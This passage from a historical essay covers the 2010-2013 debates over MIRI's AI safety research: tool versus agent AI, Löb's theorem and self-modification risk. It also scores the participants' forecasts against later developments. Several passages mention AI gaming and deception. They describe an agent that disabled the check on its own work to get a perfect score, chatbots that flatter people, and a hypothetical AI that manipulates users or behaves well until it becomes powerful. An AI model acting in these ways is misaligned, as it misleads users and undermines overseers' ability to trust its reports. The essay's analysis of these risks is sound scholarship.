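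Dai partly agreed with the critic. The summary had given him an intuitive understanding and some research ideas, but not enough detail to look for flaws. Anyone who got stuck trying to reconstruct the theory couldn't tell whether the fault was theirs or Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky admitted that his main equation contained a black box and that he couldn't yet state rigorously how to add logical uncertainty to a causal graph. But he refused to hide the gaps behind Greek letters, which he thought had kept causal decision theorists from noticing how much work they had left. His 2010 manuscript gave people something to read but didn't resolve Dai's complaint, because the formal version was still missing.

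In October 2010 Goertzel published a blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, criticising the institute's central belief that anyone who builds an advanced AI without something like a proof of its safety will probably wipe out humanity. Goertzel agreed that advanced AI was risky but could find no careful written argument for this stronger claim. Part of the case for it was that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people, and Goertzel answered that nobody builds a mind that way. He still expected a theory of AI ethics to come from combining theory with experiments on early systems, the approach that Yudkowsky had disputed in 2003.

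### Karnofsky's tools

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he wouldn't recommend the institute to donors. He thought that an AI built to maximise a supposedly Friendly utility function would be extremely dangerous, even if very able people had checked the theory. A single mistake could be fatal, and they would have had no chance to find it by testing.

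He also thought that an advanced AI needn't be an agent. Google Maps, for example, calculates the best route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. A far more capable "tool" could likewise produce a plan, show it to people and leave the decision to them. If AI developed this way, a theory of how to make agents Friendly might be irrelevant.

Yudkowsky replied the following month that a driver can judge a suggested route because it has few consequences that matter to her. A plan for something much larger has more consequences than anyone could read through, so the tool has to select which ones to report, and selecting well requires knowing what people care about. He also believed that most of the theory would apply to tools. A year later, in the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, he wrote that the work would be no less relevant if the goal were an AI that only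 produced plans.

Karnofsky was still unconvinced when he met with Yudkowsky in October 2013. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, he accepted that someone would have to solve the philosophical problems, but he thought the right laboratory was one where "you're able to poke your AI". Yudkowsky replied, according to a summary of the meeting that MIRI (2014) published, that by the time such tools existed there might be no time left to use them, and that it wasn't clear anyone could make an AI that was both very helpful with these problems and safe.

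Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist at Stanford and now head of Anthropic, suggested limiting what a tool remembers between questions to give it less opportunity to manipulate its users. Yudkowsky replied that if an AI could design an aircraft wing, have its memory erased, and still design the rest of the plane, it could also resume any scheme it had been pursuing, because whatever led it to manipulate its users the first time would do so again. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, disagreed with Yudkowsky about much else but thought he was right to ask for details. "Have humans supervise the AI" was not yet a plan, since nobody had said how supervision would change what the AI valued.

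### One design among ten billion

The longest public argument about relevance began in June 2013, when Yudkowsky announced the tiling paper on LessWrong. Jonah Sinick, a mathematician who had worked at GiveWell, wrote that there were too many unrelated ways to build an AI, and that the paper's model might be one of 10^10, all about equally likely. He argued that an AI resembling the Chinese economy would raise different safety problems from one resembling a chess program that adjusts its own weights, and that neither would have much in common with an agent that searches for proofs. His best guess was that the first general AI would have many interacting specialised modules, as he thought the human mind did, and no mathematically defined utility function.

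He therefore wanted to wait. The first bridge builders could have combined materials and shapes in trillions of ways, but each time they learned that a material was too weak, they could discard every design that used it. He expected AI developers to narrow their options in the same way, after which safety researchers would know what they were trying to make safe. He thought the research had some value, but that until then MIRI's staff could do more good by teaching people to reason well and helping careful people reach positions of influence.

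Yudkowsky answered that every computer program is unique, yet programmers don't start from nothing each time, because ideas carry over. He thought Sinick's argument seemed to imply that sixty years of AI research had achieved nothing. He would also count it as progress on self-modification if someone showed how one economy could build another without changing the prices of the things people ultimately want.

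The figure of 10^10 matters only if nothing researchers learn about one design applies to others. If a result applied to one design in a thousand, it would have a 0.1 per cent chance of being relevant, however many designs there were. Sinick gave no argument that ideas about one design rarely apply to others, and Yudkowsky gave few examples from AI safety of ideas that did.

His best example was AIXI. Nobody could build it, but its exact definition had let people say precisely what was wrong with it, such as that it could not care about anything except its sensory inputs. He hoped the tiling paper would be useful in the same way. Once the paper had shown how an agent could safely check proofs from an untrusted source, people could explain why the method fails for probabilities. He said the paper would have been worth the effort if a reader listed five important properties that its agents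 lacked.

The two eventually traced part of their disagreement to forecasts about AI in general. Sinick knew of no research programme with a reasonable chance of leading to general AI, so he didn't see what the model could be relevant to. He cited Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then at MIT, who had written that he wouldn't know how to act on worries about AI. Muehlhauser had asked Aaronson about this, and Aaronson had said that his view followed from his belief that AI was probably centuries away, and that his priorities would almost certainly change if he saw a significant chance of it within a few decades.

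Another commenter pointed out that evolution had produced people who don't have trouble with Löb's theorem, and argued that ordinary AI development would probably produce machines that don't either, because they wouldn't need a solution or because their developers would find one along the way. Christiano replied that one could have dismissed formal logic on the same grounds, since people already reasoned before anyone wrote down the rules. He was concerned that people might build powerful AI without understanding how it reasoned about itself, and so be less able to predict what it would do. He said that no one expected an AI's trouble with Löb's theorem to destroy the world.

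To show what existing theories left out, he described an agent offered $10 to destroy itself. To see why it should refuse, the agent has to recognise that its future decisions will probably be good, and an agent that relies on proofs can't establish this in general. The commenter objected that the problem seemed to affect only such agents. Christiano agreed that real AIs probably wouldn't use logic so naively, but he pointed out that using probabilities had only weakened the impossibility results, and nobody had shown how it could let an agent trust itself.

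### A billion self-modifications

In his announcement, Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted proofs because he was worried about small risks accumulating, as in the earlier example of a machine that rewrites itself 1,000 times, and not because he wanted to feel absolutely safe. If an AI modifies itself a billion times, and each modification has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting its goals, its chance of keeping them is again about 37 per cent, or 1/*e*. To raise this to 99 per cent, each modification would need a failure chance of about one in a hundred billion.

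Testing can't easily confirm a failure rate that low. To be 95 per cent confident that something fails less than once in *n* trials, you need about 3*n* trials without a failure, which here means 300 billion. The tests must also represent the conditions the AI will later face. Yudkowsky told Steinhardt that after a thousand good draws from a well-mixed barrel, he would trust the next draw to have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. He didn't think this reasoning applied to an AI growing more powerful, because the situations it met would no longer be draws from the same barrel.

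Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that aims to produce smiles. While it can make people smile only by making them happy, it does so, and its programmers may see this work 10,000 times. Once it can manufacture smiling faces directly, it stops trying to make people happy. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible because an AI that confused smiles with happiness would have too poor a model of the world to achieve much. Yudkowsky replied that the AI had always understood the difference and that its programmers had misunderstood the AI.

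With proofs, the risk of failure need not grow with the number of modifications, because if the axioms are true, so is every theorem. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the axioms misdescribe the machine, and no other way for a proof to go wrong. Then the AI has at least a 99 per cent chance of getting through all its modifications safely, whether it makes ten or a billion. The proofs would have to concern the right property, and an AI can't prove much about the outside world. Yudkowsky wanted proofs only about the AI's own reasoning and the chips it runs on, and chip designers already use proofs to verify their chips. He also allowed that the eventual solution might not use theorems at all, provided its risk of failure didn't grow with each modification either.

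Someone in the thread replied that the chance of failure might shrink with each modification. If it is 0.01 for the first, 0.001 for the second, 0.0001 for the third and so on, the total is less than 2 per cent, however many modifications follow. Even a much slower decline would help a great deal. If the chance at the *n*th modification is 0.01/*n*, the AI has about an 81 per cent chance of surviving a billion of them. But someone asked why the chances should shrink if they were independent, and thought it implausible that people or weaker AIs would solve enough of the AI's problems in time. A successor may be better at checking its own changes, but those changes may also be harder to check.

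Steinhardt suggested a tool from statistics, the martingale, which is a random quantity whose expected next value always equals its present one. Fallenstein worked out what he might mean with the example of a civilisation that wants to survive forever. Let *X* be the share of the universe's resources that the civilisation controls, from 0 to 1. Suppose that the civilisation is finished if *X* ever reaches 0, and that it never acts in a way that lowers the expected value of *X*. Since *X* can't exceed 1, its expected value at any later time can't exceed the probability that the civilisation still exists. A civilisation that starts with a share of 0.9 therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of lasting forever, even though it may take risks.

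The rule permits few such risks. Starting from 0.9, the civilisation may accept a 1 per cent chance of ruin only if success would raise its share to at least 0.9/0.99, or about 0.909. Ten successful gambles of this kind would bring it to about 0.995. It could not accept an eleventh, because success would have to raise its share above 1.

For an AI, *X* would measure its safety. Fallenstein thought this mostly restated the problem, because it didn't explain how to find such a measure or build an AI that obeyed the rule. Steinhardt considered a restatement valuable because it suggested designing an AI that would take a risk only if it expected to learn enough to reduce later risks. Yudkowsky still couldn't see where the guarantees for the individual steps would come from.

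### Steinhardt's critique

Steinhardt already thought MIRI separated self-modification too sharply from ordinary learning, since any program that learns is modifying itself. In November 2013 he set out a fuller critique in a comment on Muehlhauser's *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*. He thought MIRI had oversold Christiano's probabilistic logic, and that it had found easy results about program cooperation partly because it was studying a kind of decision theory that it had invented and nobody else used. He wrote that as a high-school student he had amused himself in much the same way, by inventing mathematical objects and studying their properties.

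He had two reasons for doubting that the Löbian obstacle mattered. People predict their own behaviour well enough without running into Löb's theorem, and he had seen no argument that AIs would be different. Engineers also routinely prove facts about programs, even though no method can settle such questions for every program.

Engineers use a program analyser to check whether a program meets a requirement, such as never using memory that it hasn't reserved. The analyser returns "yes" with a proof, "no" with a counterexample, or "unsure". To make the task manageable, it can sort all the states the program might reach into a finite number of groups and draw an arrow from one group to another whenever any state in the first could lead to a state in the second. The arrows may allow some routes that the program could never take, but if no route leads to a forbidden state, the program is certainly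 safe. An AI whose analyser returned "unsure" for one modification could look for another that was easier to check.

Fallenstein answered that an AI could acceptably reject some safe modifications because it couldn't prove them safe, so undecidability wasn't the difficulty. The problem was that it would have to reject the important ones. The first AI in a long series can't analyse the millionth in detail, so it has to argue that each AI in the series builds only safe successors. Fallenstein pointed out that Steinhardt himself argued this way when he assumed that an AI would stay safe if it demanded a proof for every modification. Löb's theorem prevents the AI from making the same argument about itself.

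A commenter imagined a robot baking cakes in a box that also contains a button that kills a puppy. A flawless safety module vetoes any plan that might press the button. The robot's planner can also propose changes to the code, which the module can veto too. The commenter suggested that the module would surely let the planner replace a slow sorting method with a fast one. The module could allow this because the two methods provably give the same results. Goertzel and Dai gave a similar answer to the Gödel machine problem in 2004. But this argument doesn't help if the planner proposes a cleverer safety module that would approve things the old one can't evaluate.

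To answer the point about people, Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a copy of his brain, running on a computer, that was trying to become superintelligent without changing its values. The copy would need billions of modifications, most of them small. Fallenstein expected that if it relied on ordinary careful judgment, it would either end up with different values or stop early because it couldn't be confident enough to continue. Formal proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to reach the necessary confidence.

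Christiano conceded that Muehlhauser had overstated the importance of his result. But he thought something needed explaining even if people had no trouble predicting themselves. No formal theory yet captured the thought "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality".

Steinhardt then repeated his objection that human reasoning seemed so far from running into Löb's theorem that the theorem was an odd place to start, and that MIRI had offered no concrete case in which the obstacle would cause trouble. Fallenstein could describe simple artificial agents that ran into the obstacle, but not a realistic AI, since nobody knew how to write one. Fallenstein asked whether Steinhardt believed that some way of reasoning, closer to a person's than to formal logic, would be safe enough for an AI that rewrites itself. Steinhardt said that this was essentially right, but neither had evidence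 that could settle the question.

Steinhardt did believe that AI safety was a real problem. In a conversation that MIRI (2014) summarised the following January, he said he would introduce the problem by pointing to the harm that badly engineered systems cause and to people's growing reliance on systems that act by themselves. Muehlhauser had once drafted a similar case, but said that some people weren't excited by it.

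### How the predictions fared

The participants in the October 2013 meeting disagreed on several points that later events could test.

| Question | Critics | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Will logic or statistics lead to advanced AI? | Steinhardt thought logical methods unlikely to scale | A Friendly AI will need lawful probabilistic reasoning and a transparent utility function |
| Can people build an AI that just answers questions? | Steinhardt and Amodei thought it fairly plausible | It is really hard |
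| Will AI below human level do much to build later AI? | Steinhardt thought not | Very powerful AI will come about partly by working on itself |
| Will people be able to examine an AI's internal state? | Steinhardt and Amodei thought it shouldn't be too hard | It will often be opaque at first and only partly readable later |
| Is the AI that manufactures smiles a realistic worry? | Steinhardt and Amodei thought not | It illustrates a worrying class of failures |

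Steinhardt was right about logic, since the leading systems of 2026 are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of data, and nobody wrote a utility function for them. Yudkowsky was describing what a Friendly AI would need, not what people would build first, so these systems don't refute him. In the same meeting, Muehlhauser said the quickest route to general AI was probably a massive patchwork of machine learning and other techniques, which he distinguished from a system designed for safety.

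The critics were also right that question-answering AI was feasible. Yudkowsky had guessed that a version without goals would take fifty years longer to develop than Friendly AI. Chatbots now answer questions in ordinary English, and no one has built a Friendly AI in his sense. But developers soon gave the same models the ability to carry out long tasks on their own, so Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents has offered less protection than he hoped. It is also unclear whether chatbots lack goals in the sense Yudkowsky meant.

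Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about AI's role in building later AI. Willison (2026) quotes a June 2026 document in which Anthropic refers to "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development" and describes measures it has taken in response. The models mostly help as human engineers would, by writing code and running experiments, and don't redesign their own goals.

He was also closer to being right about internal states. Researchers can identify some of the concepts a neural network uses, but they can't yet fully explain how a large one reaches its answers.

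Small versions of the smile problem are now familiar. Models that learn from people's approval tend to flatter them, and one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments earned a perfect score by disabling the check on its work. Steinhardt and Amodei had expected an AI with the smile problem to be too confused to be effective. But a modern chatbot may flatter people even though it can explain the difference between pleasing and helping them. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that the AI would understand the problem, unlike its programmers. Nobody has tested the extreme version, in which the AI behaves well until it becomes much more powerful than people.

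One of Yudkowsky's forecasts failed quickly. When Steinhardt said that developers would have a strong incentive to work out how an AI could learn its goals from people, Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky said he expected that would still be true in thirty years. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Shane Legg and three colleagues published a method for training a neural network on people's judgments of which of two behaviours was better. Developers later used versions of it to train chatbots. Yudkowsky could object that this teaches a model what people approve of rather than what they would want on reflection, a distinction he had drawn at the meeting.

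Sinick was right that the first very capable systems would have no explicit utility function. His prediction of specialised modules was less accurate, because a single network now performs most of a system's tasks in many different fields. Safety researchers mostly study these networks directly, as he had recommended, and their experiments have revealed faults that no one could have predicted from the tiling paper. But he favoured waiting partly because he saw no path to general AI, and the path turned out to be short. Aaronson, who later spent two years working on AI safety at OpenAI, was also wrong to believe that AI was centuries away.

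Karnofsky's hope that better AI would help with the theory has begun to come true. AI agents wrote most of the computer-checked proofs about program cooperation that Duclaux and colleagues published in 2026. Yudkowsky's warning about time is harder to assess, though MIRI concluded in 2024 that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed soon enough.

The argument from a billion self-modifications remains untested. Yudkowsky was concerned with an AI that chooses its own changes, including changes to how it judges later ones, with no one able to check the outcome. In one sense, as Steinhardt said, learning systems modify themselves constantly, and training a large model involves vast numbers of small adjustments that nobody proves safe. But a fixed procedure makes those adjustments, and the developers can test the result before anyone uses it. In the 2013 discussion, someone at MIRI estimated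 that strongly self-modifying systems were at least fifteen years away, or 2028 at the earliest.

Some people who still work on the problem have moved towards Steinhardt's view of logic. *Seeking Collaborators* invited volunteers to help develop decision theories inspired by UDT and prove that agents using them would tile. In the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, a researcher said they had "lost interest in the Löbian approach" because results based on probability seemed strong enough and their solutions looked less suspicious.
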